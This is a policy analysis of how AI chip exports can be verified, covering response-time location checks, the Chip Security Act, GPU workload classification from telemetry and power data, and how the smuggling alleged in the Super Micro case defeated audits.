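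If a trusted server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A reply in 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of the server. That range includes Shenzhen, but the chip could also be in Singapore, where a congested connection could easily have caused the delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls response time "one-sided evidence" because an operator can slow a reply down but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A verifier can therefore use a fast reply to confirm that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply is only a reason to ask more questions.

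The closer a site is to a border, the closer the server has to be. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China. A chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within 1 millisecond can't be in China, but a 2-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 200 km of the server, an area that includes part of China. If the chip replies to several servers, it must be within the distance each reply allows.

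*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended using response times rather than GPS to locate chips. Response times are much less precise than GPS, but they are harder to fake.

Timed, signed replies are also better evidence of a chip's location than its internet address. In October 2026, the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the public. The chips' internet addresses appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that this was not definitive, because the operators could have been routing traffic through China from another country. A signed reply within a few milliseconds to a trusted server in a Chinese city would have been much stronger evidence that the chips were in China.

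### How accurate the tests have been

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes tests that researchers ran on rented GPUs without special access from the operator or Nvidia. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time connections to a rented B200. Of the 169 devices that got a response, the researchers discarded one because its reported time was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data center where the operator said it was. The nearest device got a response in 0.79 milliseconds, so the B200 could be at most 79 km from it. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tested.

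The same method placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 km of its stated site and again ruled out all 11 false locations. The result was less precise because the nearest usable device was farther away, up to 298 km. A simpler test could only place chips on roughly the right continent, and it sometimes accepted a wrong city nearby.

These results are encouraging for telling Malaysia from China, but the tests were small. The researchers compared their estimates with the operators' stated locations, and there is no sign that any operator tried to deceive them. The network timing located a machine that answered on the internet but didn't prove which GPU was inside it, so the researchers had to identify the GPU separately, from tiny differences in how fast each chip's parts reach its memory.

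*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) also identifies chips by their physical quirks, which could help if someone copied a chip's secret key. The researchers ran the same program 20 times on each of 24 rented H200s. Each GPU's results were generally close together and differed from those of other GPUs, but occasionally they varied considerably. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. At 100 km per millisecond, the chip could be up to 290,000 km away, so the fingerprint can help identify the chip, but locating it requires a faster test.

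Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to tell some sites in Singapore from sites across the strait in Malaysia. It is enough to show whether a chip has gone to Shenzhen, but if a license covered only one building, it could not confirm that the chip was there.

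### What the check depends on

Even with excellent timing, a chip maker can get false location results if its chips' secret keys leak. If someone copies the key out of a GPU in Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore can sign replies as if it were the GPU and respond in 5 milliseconds. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each request to the GPU, and the trip to Shenzhen and back would add at least 26 milliseconds.

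**Trustworthy reference servers.** Someone who takes over a reference server can make it record false times. The verifier also needs to know exactly where each server is. The wrongly registered device in the B200 test shows that the verifier can get this wrong even without an attack. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

Private fiber and other fast links can make a chip appear closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. The verifier can avoid this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which no link can exceed. This makes the radius of each circle of possible locations 50% larger, but a 5-millisecond reply still means that the chip is within 750 km.

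**The chip must be online.** A GPU in a crate or warehouse cannot respond, so, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method cannot detect diversion between export and installation as it happens. If an operator has promised to install 500 GPUs by March and none has responded by May, the verifier knows that something is wrong, but the chips may have been gone for months.

Vendor software depends on a cooperating operator, because an operator can block its messages or uninstall it. In a bare-metal rental, the tenant controls what runs on the server and might remove the vendor's software too. Missing messages are useful evidence only if the verifier has a list of the chips that should be reporting and knows how many normally fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate,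 an operator with 2,000 GPUs would replace about nine a year. If 200 stopped reporting in one month, hardware failure would not be a plausible explanation, although a network fault might be.

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the reference servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is very little for Nvidia, though it excludes the cost of investigating chips that don't respond or that send suspicious replies.

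### Location does not reveal the tenant

Location checks, like site visits, can show that every chip is in place but not who is renting it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

Besides location, Fleet Intelligence collects data such as how busy each GPU is. These readings may or may not show what kind of work a tenant is doing, but they do not identify the tenant's owner or clients. Cloud tenants can use the service themselves, so Nvidia may sometimes learn which account enrolled a rented server, but the account name alone would not identify the tenant's ultimate parent company.

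For the remote access rule, location checks mainly help verify the operator's reported inventory. If an operator reports 2,000 GPUs and the checks find 2,400 at the site, the mismatch shows that its figures are wrong, even without a review of the customer list.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026.

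*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require covered chips sent to or within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism". As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip had been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law.

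The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as facility inspections, company attestations (statements, not the cryptographic kind) or timed signals. The bill would not necessarily require response-time checks.

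Accounts differ on who would choose the method. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supports the bill, says companies could pick the one that suits them. Rehman, who has no legal training, says Commerce would decide. The wording she quotes tells the Secretary to impose the requirement, so Commerce could probably narrow the options even if it left companies some choice.

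Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest operator could have time to prepare. She thinks the one-year deadline is too long, although Commerce could act sooner.

The Senate reportedly added the Chip Security Act to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, in July 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) confirms that the measure was in the Senate version by November. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, had agreed to include it in the final package. People familiar with the talks said it had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the measure was likely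 to become law.

Eastland describes the expected requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. If the final text accepts inventory monitoring, Nvidia might be able to use Fleet Intelligence to comply, even where the software doesn't use response times. CSET's researchers would probably consider that too weak. In their comparison of five kinds of checks, which Tavenner describes, inventory tools weren't secure enough, and only physical inspections and response-time checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

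The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, so it would not address the gap concerning tenants. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defense package, includes provisions on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers.

### The dispute over tracking

Supporters argue that location checks would let the United States export more chips with less smuggling. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous exports, which allow more smuggling. With better information about where chips are, BIS could approve more sales and focus its investigators on suspicious cases.

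CSET's simulations give this some support. Across more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, response-time checks always detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. But the simulations do not show how much smuggling either kind of check would prevent. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that response-time checks would raise smugglers' costs, but that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling this would deter.

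The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia was more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

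Since then, Nvidia has announced that it will require a tool that it says can verify location, so it's hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible. A better objection is that it is untested. The public tests involved a few rented GPUs and no determined cheating, whereas the law would cover chips worldwide, including some held by people trying to evade it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring only what is practicable and by allowing audits instead.

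Nvidia also disputes the need for tracking. Responding to Lava's findings, it said that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", and that smuggling was "a nonfactor" compared with the computing power China already has. But court cases include only detected smuggling. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is meant to include undetected smuggling too, which makes it very uncertain.

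In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US limits. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report in which the regulator raised "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system for someone other than its owner. The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence that the H20 has one.

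Nvidia said in its December 2025 announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this, because the customer installs it and Nvidia says the software cannot change the GPU's configuration. A response-time check also works without a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a random number and send it back.

Buyers still have some reason to be cautious. They can read the agent's source code, but attestation also depends on Nvidia's firmware, keys and reference values, which they largely have to trust. New firmware for location checks could contain mistakes that attackers exploit. If a customer agrees to install whatever firmware Nvidia sends, a later version could also do things the current one does not. Independent security reviews would reduce these risks, but would probably not satisfy a government that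 distrusts American suppliers in general.

American critics compare the Chip Security Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks would not decrypt anything. It says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so no agency would get a live feed.

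That is a good answer for a check that records only a chip's identity and response time, but it is less reassuring for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia readings on utilization, network use and containers. An operator in Malaysia might be happy to prove that its GPUs are in Malaysia but not want an American supplier to know how busy they are. Nvidia could address much of this concern by letting operators submit signed location results separately from the rest of the telemetry.

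## Inferring what chips are used for from usage data

Customer records and location checks might show that an online shop based in Hangzhou is renting 900 H100s in Osaka, but not what it uses them for. The exception for commercial recommender systems applies if the shop uses the chips only to rank products, but not if it also trains language models, the kind of work that most concerns BIS.

An operator that has promised not to look at its customers' code or data can still try to infer what kind of work the chips are doing from usage data, such as how much power they draw and how much traffic passes between them. In tests, researchers can now tell AI training from other work more than 95 percent of the time. But the main experiments have not included recommender systems, so they don't directly answer the question that the exception raises.

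### Evidence of exclusive use

Usage data can more easily disprove a claim that chips are used only for a stated purpose than prove it. For example, eleven months of ordinary-looking records cannot rule out that the chips were used for a language model in the twelfth month.

Finding AI training on the chips would not disprove a tenant's claim that it uses them for recommender systems. The rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, defines recommender systems as "SI tools", so BIS expects them to use AI, and the wording seems to cover training a recommender as well as running one. Many companies constantly retrain their recommenders on the latest clicks and purchases. A verifier therefore has to find out what kind of model the tenant trained, which is harder than finding out whether it trained one.

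BIS does not appear to have said what due diligence material is enough for the report that the exception requires. The shop and its operator could build a reasonable case as follows:

- The operator reserves particular servers for the recommender and keeps complete usage records for them.
- The shop lists every program it runs on those servers, and an independent engineer compares the list with the installed software.
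- The engineer confirms that the programs produce scores or lists of existing products, not new text or images.
- The shop shows that the number of ranking requests is in proportion to its visitors and sales.

The software review is probably the strongest of these, because the exception also requires the system to be designed exclusively for recommendations, and usage data cannot show what a program was designed to do. Usage records can show whether the pattern of work changed after the engineer left. They can't show that the purpose was commercial, because software that ranks videos for shoppers could use the chips in much the same way as software that ranks surveillance clips for the police.

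### How the three kinds of work differ

Training a language model means repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and make predictions (the forward pass), work out how much each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and then adjust the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as just processing it. The chips must also combine their results regularly, so the cluster's activity follows a repeating cycle.

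Serving a finished model takes only forward passes. The chips first process the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time, at a speed usually limited by how fast they can read their memory.

A recommender keeps most of its weights in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user, product or other item. To make a suggestion, the chips look up the relevant rows and feed them into a fairly small neural network. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) describes five of Google's recommenders. Their networks have 50 million to 300 million weights, but each model also has hundreds of tables, some with up to 300 million rows. If each row held 100 numbers of four bytes, a 300-million-row table would take up 120 gigabytes, while the largest network would take up 1.2 gigabytes.

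The table shows what an operator would typically see in each case.

| Signal | Training a large language model | Serving a language model | Running a recommender | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per job | Hundreds or thousands working as one | Many separate copies, each on one or a few servers | Many small serving copies, plus larger training jobs | Adapting an existing language model may take only one server |
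| Duration | Days to months | Continuous, following demand | Continuous, with frequent retraining | Both kinds of serving can run all year |
| Power draw | High, with regular dips | Irregular, following requests | Often lower, because the chips wait for memory | Recommender training can have regular dips too |
| Memory use | High and steady | Weights, plus a cache that grows with each conversation | Large tables, with little arithmetic for their size | All three can fill the memory |
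| Processor utilization | High and steady | High while reading prompts, often lower in arithmetic terms while generating | Low in arithmetic terms during lookups | Reading many long prompts can resemble training |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, repeating with each step | Lighter, often within one server | Exchanges of table rows | Some language models exchange data in a similar way |
| Traffic to the outside | Training data in, occasional large copies of the model out | Prompts in, text out | Short requests in, lists of items out, and a stream of new click data | Both kinds of serving follow users' daily habits |

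Job size is the easiest signal to check, since the operator already has it for compute accounting. Google's initial training runs used 128 TPUv4 chips, which together have about the same TPP as 36 H100s. If the Hangzhou shop ran one job on all 900 H100s for two months, the operator would have good reason to ask why. But a big shop may run dozens of recommenders at once, and some newer recommenders are much larger than Google's five.

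Processor utilization is usually measured as the share of time in which a GPU was running any program, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can still show 100 percent. Memory bandwidth use, which Nvidia's fleet software also tracks, helps to distinguish a chip that is calculating from one that is mostly reading data from memory.

Even with better readings, a single snapshot is often not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic each did per byte of data moved. In 101 of them (35 percent), the result was within the range for training. They concluded that a monitor has to look at how the readings change over time.

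Traffic between chips has some of the clearest patterns. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) models language-model training as a cycle of communication that repeats with each batch of data. Depending on how the developer divides the work, 80 to 100 percent of the traffic stays inside individual servers. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) found that traffic differed between types of training, such as language and vision, but was similar within each type. This suggests that recommender systems might also have a recognizable pattern, although the paper does not list any among its models.

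Ordinary engineering can obscure these patterns. *RecIS* (2025), which describes software for training recommenders, treats memory access as the main limit on table lookups. A later paper on the same software, *RecIS* (2026), describes preparing data for future steps while the chips compute the current one. This overlap saves time but probably also makes the separate phases harder to see from outside.

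The designs are also converging. *When KV Meets Embeddings* (2026) covers generative recommenders, which combine embedding tables with the kind of cache that language models use. Such a system may predict a shopper's next purchase much as a language model predicts the next word. If it only picks from existing products, it may still qualify for the exception, even though its usage data could look much like a chatbot's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart for similar reasons.

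### Experiments on classifying workloads

Data center operators first classified workloads mainly to run their machines more efficiently. In 2021, researchers at MIT and its partners released monitoring logs from one of the university's computing clusters. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss et al., 2021) mentions finding policy violations as one possible use of such logs.

The following year, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) invited others to identify AI jobs from the data in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They had labeled 3,430 jobs that trained 26 kinds of neural network on Nvidia V100s. Each test recording contained about 60 seconds of seven GPU readings, including utilization, memory, temperature and power. Their best method was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. It identified the correct network in 93 percent of recordings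 from the middle of a job, but in 82 to 83 percent of those from the first minute, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data in the same way.

Those results showed that GPU readings contain a lot of information about the job being run. But the jobs were all training runs for image, language or graph networks, with no recommendation models, and nobody tried to mislead the classifier. A job that used several GPUs also produced several similar recordings, which would have made the test easier if one job's recordings were split between the classifier's training and test data.

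Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is closer to what an operator would need. They recorded nine GPU readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included AI training, serving, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Using 30-second recordings, their random forest classifier was 98.2 percent accurate in identifying whether a GPU was training an AI model. It wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of recordings of other work as training.

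They also tested the classifier on deliberately disguised training. When the adversary knew how an earlier version worked and used a kind of disguise missing from the new version's training data, average detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent. On servers with several GPUs, it stayed above 99 percent for every kind of disguise they tried. These are good results for a cheap method, but the listed workloads include no recommenders. The researchers acknowledge gaps in predictive analytics, data processing and serving many users at once, all common at companies that run recommenders.

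The readings also have to be genuine. An operator that controls a server's underlying software can trust its own readings of a tenant's work, but BIS has less reason to trust readings from an operator it is investigating. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where a verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip. These measurements can help show that a GPU is busy, but not what it is doing.

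An external sensor avoids some of this dependence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

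The non-AI work included random memory reads, which resemble a recommender's table lookups, but not a complete recommender. The recordings of models serving users covered only reading prompts, not generating answers. The researchers also tested four kinds of disguised training. Their classifier caught at least 99 percent of three kinds and 48 to 88 percent of the fourth, and an extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the models the researchers measured.

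*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) then tested two published versions of that classifier on another set of recordings. One version labeled all the lawful prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but missed one run of hidden training entirely. So good results on one set of jobs may not carry over to another, even on the same model of GPU.

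In Kimpson's own method, an inspector records the power pattern of the work that the operator has declared, and software raises an alarm when the chip departs from those recordings, rather than trying to recognize training. On one H200 running a small language model, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings that contained undeclared training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The false-alarm rate during actual serving is therefore very uncertain, with an upper limit of about six an hour.

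This approach could suit the recommender exception well. The inspector would record the Hangzhou shop's recommenders, and an alarm would mean that the chips were doing something else, whether or not it was training. But the shop's legitimate work keeps changing. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the method flagged all prompt reading. With a shorter reference recorded in a single session, it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A shop that introduces a new recommender every week would have to update its recordings constantly, and an inspector would have to check that they contained only permitted work.

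Measuring a whole data center's power draw might also be enough to classify its workloads. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site where training produces a cycle of high and low power about once a second. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With the strongest disguise they tested, 13 percent of day-long runs still escaped detection. The method detects a regular power cycle rather than training itself, and the researchers warn that some lawful serving could have one too. Recommender training might also trigger it, in which case the method alone would be a poor test of the exception.

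None of the 2026 experiments on real chips used more than eight GPUs at a time, while a single tenant needs 758 H100s to cross the license threshold. Larger jobs may be easier to recognize because their chips communicate more, but that needs testing. The most useful next experiment would run language models and several companies' recommender systems on the same large cluster, compare their usage data, and include some tenants with a reason to mislead.

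### How to treat a flag

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when prohibited jobs are rare. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are prohibited, with a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time on each kind. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited jobs | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Lawful jobs | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
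| All jobs | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags nearly all the prohibited jobs, but it also flags about 50 lawful ones. A flagged job therefore has about a 16 percent chance of being prohibited (9.5 ÷ 59). An operator that cut off every flagged tenant would be wrong about five times out of six. For at least half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 percent of lawful jobs.

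The flags are still useful. Before the check, each job had a 1 percent chance of being prohibited, so a flagged job is 16 times as likely to be prohibited. The operator can review 59 jobs instead of 1,000 and expect to find nine or ten of the ten prohibited jobs. At two hours per job, that would take about 118 hours instead of 2,000.

Continuous monitoring makes false flags a bigger problem. A month contains 86,400 periods of 30 seconds, so at Rahman and Tajdari's error rate of 3.1 percent, a GPU doing only lawful work would produce more than 2,600 false flags. Operators can reduce false alarms by acting only on patterns that persist. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raises an alarm only if it flags three of five consecutive recordings.

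Running the same test again helps less if its errors have a common cause. For example, a lawful recommender system with an unusual design may set off the classifier every day. A second check that uses a different kind of evidence helps more. If it were also 95 percent accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about nine prohibited jobs and two or three lawful ones would fail both checks, so a job that failed both would have about a 78 percent chance of being prohibited.

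Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The operator could first look for a simple explanation in its own records, such as a hardware fault or a new type of server. It could then ask the tenant what ran at that time and compare the answer with the declared list of programs. If the tenant's answer didn't fit, an independent engineer could examine the software. Suspending the service would make sense if the tenant refused to cooperate or the engineer found work outside the exception.

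The operator should also record how it resolved each flag. Under the EAR, BIS can infer knowledge from ignored warning signs, so an operator that collected 59 flags and investigated none could be in a worse legal position than one that never ran the classifier. This risk gives operators a reason not to monitor usage, unless BIS requires monitoring or makes clear that it will treat a properly investigated false alarm as evidence of good compliance.

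## Testing operators' reports against independent evidence

The operator being checked produces the inventories, customer lists and usage data. If it wants to hide 1,000 chips, it can leave them out of every record, and the records will still agree with each other. Even signed replies from chips reach Nvidia only if someone has enrolled the server. To find the missing chips, a verifier needs evidence from somebody else, such as the seller, the electricity company or a former employee.

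### Making the chip count add up

Auditors check a warehouse by comparing what came in with what is still there and what went out. A verifier can do the same with chips:

shipped = installed + in storage + returned + resold + scrapped

installed = allocated to tenants + idle

Suppose sellers' records show that an operator near Kuala Lumpur has received 5,000 H100s. The operator declares 4,000 installed, 600 in storage, 150 returned, 200 resold and 20 scrapped, which leaves 30 missing. Thirty H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 475,000, or 4 percent of the 12 million threshold. A clerical error could easily explain a gap of that size, but a gap of 1,000 would be much harder to explain.

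A dishonest operator can make the total balance by putting missing chips in whichever category is hardest to check, so the verifier needs separate evidence for each category. The seller can confirm returns, the new owner can confirm a resale, and a recycler can list the serial numbers of the chips it destroyed. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 18 of 4,000 chips would fail in a year, so a report of 20 scrapped chips is believable but a report of 400 is not. Missing chips are easiest to hide by reporting them as stored, because a stored chip uses no electricity and can't respond to a location check.

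The second equation can expose hidden use. If the operator declares 3,000 chips allocated and 1,000 idle, the idle ones should use much less power than the busy ones. But if the operator records the wrong company as the tenant of 800 chips, both equations still balance.

An inspector may also find more chips than the known sellers delivered. If the inspector counts 4,300 and the sellers delivered only 4,000, the operator may have bought the other 300 secondhand or from a smuggler. Serial numbers would help show where they came from.

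### Where outside evidence comes from

| Evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' shipment records | How many chips the operator received, and which ones | The buyer's address may not be the destination, and employees can falsify records |
| Customs data | Chips entering and leaving a country | Shippers can describe goods vaguely or falsely |
| Serial-number inventories | Whether the chips on site are the ones the seller delivered | Someone can move a label |
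| Electricity use | Whether the declared number of chips is plausible | Power draw varies with the work |
| Satellite images | Whether a site has enough buildings, cooling units and power equipment | They cannot show the chips |
| Site inspections | What is there on the day | The operator may have time to prepare |
| Third-party audits | Contracts, bills and inventories | The auditor may depend on the company it is checking |
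| Whistleblowers | Hidden tenants and false records | They may be mistaken or have a grudge |
| Host-government disclosures | Imports and power use across many operators | They often repeat what operators declare |

Vendors' records are the natural starting point, but a verifier has to use the delivery address rather than the billing address. Singapore accounted for 28 percent of Nvidia's revenue but only about 1 percent of its deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore AI chip court case adjourned until August*. Many companies pay from Singapore for goods that go elsewhere.

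Vendors' employees can also take part in a smuggling scheme. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two employees of the American server maker Super Micro Computer. A verifier should therefore compare the vendor's records with those of the freight company and the customs service as well as the operator's.

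### Checking 4,000 H100s against the electricity meter

A data center's electricity supplier usually has no stake in how many chips the operator declares. To use its readings, the verifier first estimates how much power the declared chips should need:

expected power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

If an H100 and its share of the server and network use 1.2 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent, the 4,000 H100s would need 4,000 × 1.2 × 1.3 kilowatts, or about 6.2 megawatts. These inputs are assumptions, and a real check would need measurements from the site.

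Chips aren't always fully loaded, and cooling needs change with the weather. If the monthly average is between 0.8 and 1.2 kilowatts per chip and the overhead is between 20 and 40 percent, 4,000 H100s could use from 3.8 to 6.7 megawatts. A reading of 3 megawatts would contradict the declaration. But 2,500 chips averaging 1.2 kilowatts each, with 40 percent overhead, would use 4.2 megawatts, which is within the range for 4,000. The check is certain to detect a shortfall only if fewer than about 2,290 chips are running, so more than 1,700 of the 4,000, or 43 percent, could be missing without the monthly reading proving it. Those 1,700 chips have about 27 million aggregate TPP.

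A supervised test would be much more precise. The operator could run every server at full load for an hour while an inspector reads a meter on the servers' own supply, which excludes cooling. If the verifier knows the power per chip to within 5 percent, 4,000 chips should use between 4.56 and 5.04 megawatts. The test would then always catch a shortfall of more than about 380 chips, or 10 percent, and would often catch a smaller one. A shortfall of 380 H100s would still amount to about 6 million TPP, half the license threshold.

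A determined operator could make up the difference in power use with older chips or electric heaters. The inspector can make this harder by asking the operator to turn randomly chosen racks on and off and checking whether the meter reading changes as expected. These checks don't work for chips that the operator says are in storage, since stored chips draw no power.

Power data is more useful for testing an accelerator count that the operator has already declared than for working out the count from scratch, especially if the operator also has to declare the chip models. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an objection from Tom's Hardware that working out the number of accelerators from power use alone is "virtually impossible", which is right if the verifier has no other information.

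### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a scheme that allegedly defeated both a company audit and serial-number records. The men charged are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

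According to the indictment, the men had a Southeast Asian company order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

To satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work, where the buyer was supposed to be keeping its purchases, and used some of them for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. According to the indictment, as quoted by Scannell (2026) in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer instead of carrying out the inspection, while Sun sent photos and videos of the dummies.

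Some of the same dummy servers were used again when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* reports that this inspection took place in December 2025 and that Sun lied to the Commerce official.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice and conspiracy to violate export controls. The court will sentence him in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer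 as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the prosecutors' wider allegations as unproven in court. Singapore is also investigating and has complained that Super Micro gave it only limited cooperation. The company disputes this.

If the allegations are true, the inspectors' mistake was to rely on stickers and photographs. An inspector who opened a few boxes and switched on the servers would have quickly found that they did not work. Inspectors can test a random sample instead of every server. If 50 of 500 servers in a warehouse are dummies, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one. The inspector has to choose the sample on the day of the inspection and read the serial numbers electronically from the chips.

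The seller may also have financial reasons not to investigate a buyer closely. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the Southeast Asian buyer accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025. An auditor who reports a customer of that size may cost their employer a lot of money, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the sales chain appoint and pay the auditor.

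### How many chips smugglers take

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Court cases give a minimum, but prosecutors usually report dollars rather than chips.

NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) describes a Georgia case in which the defendants allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, or $227,000 each. At that price, and with eight GPUs per server, a rough estimate is that the $510 million in the Super Micro indictment would buy 18,000 GPUs, and the full $2.5 billion would buy 88,000. Servers with newer chips cost more, and if the average price was twice as high, the figures would be about 9,000 and 44,000.

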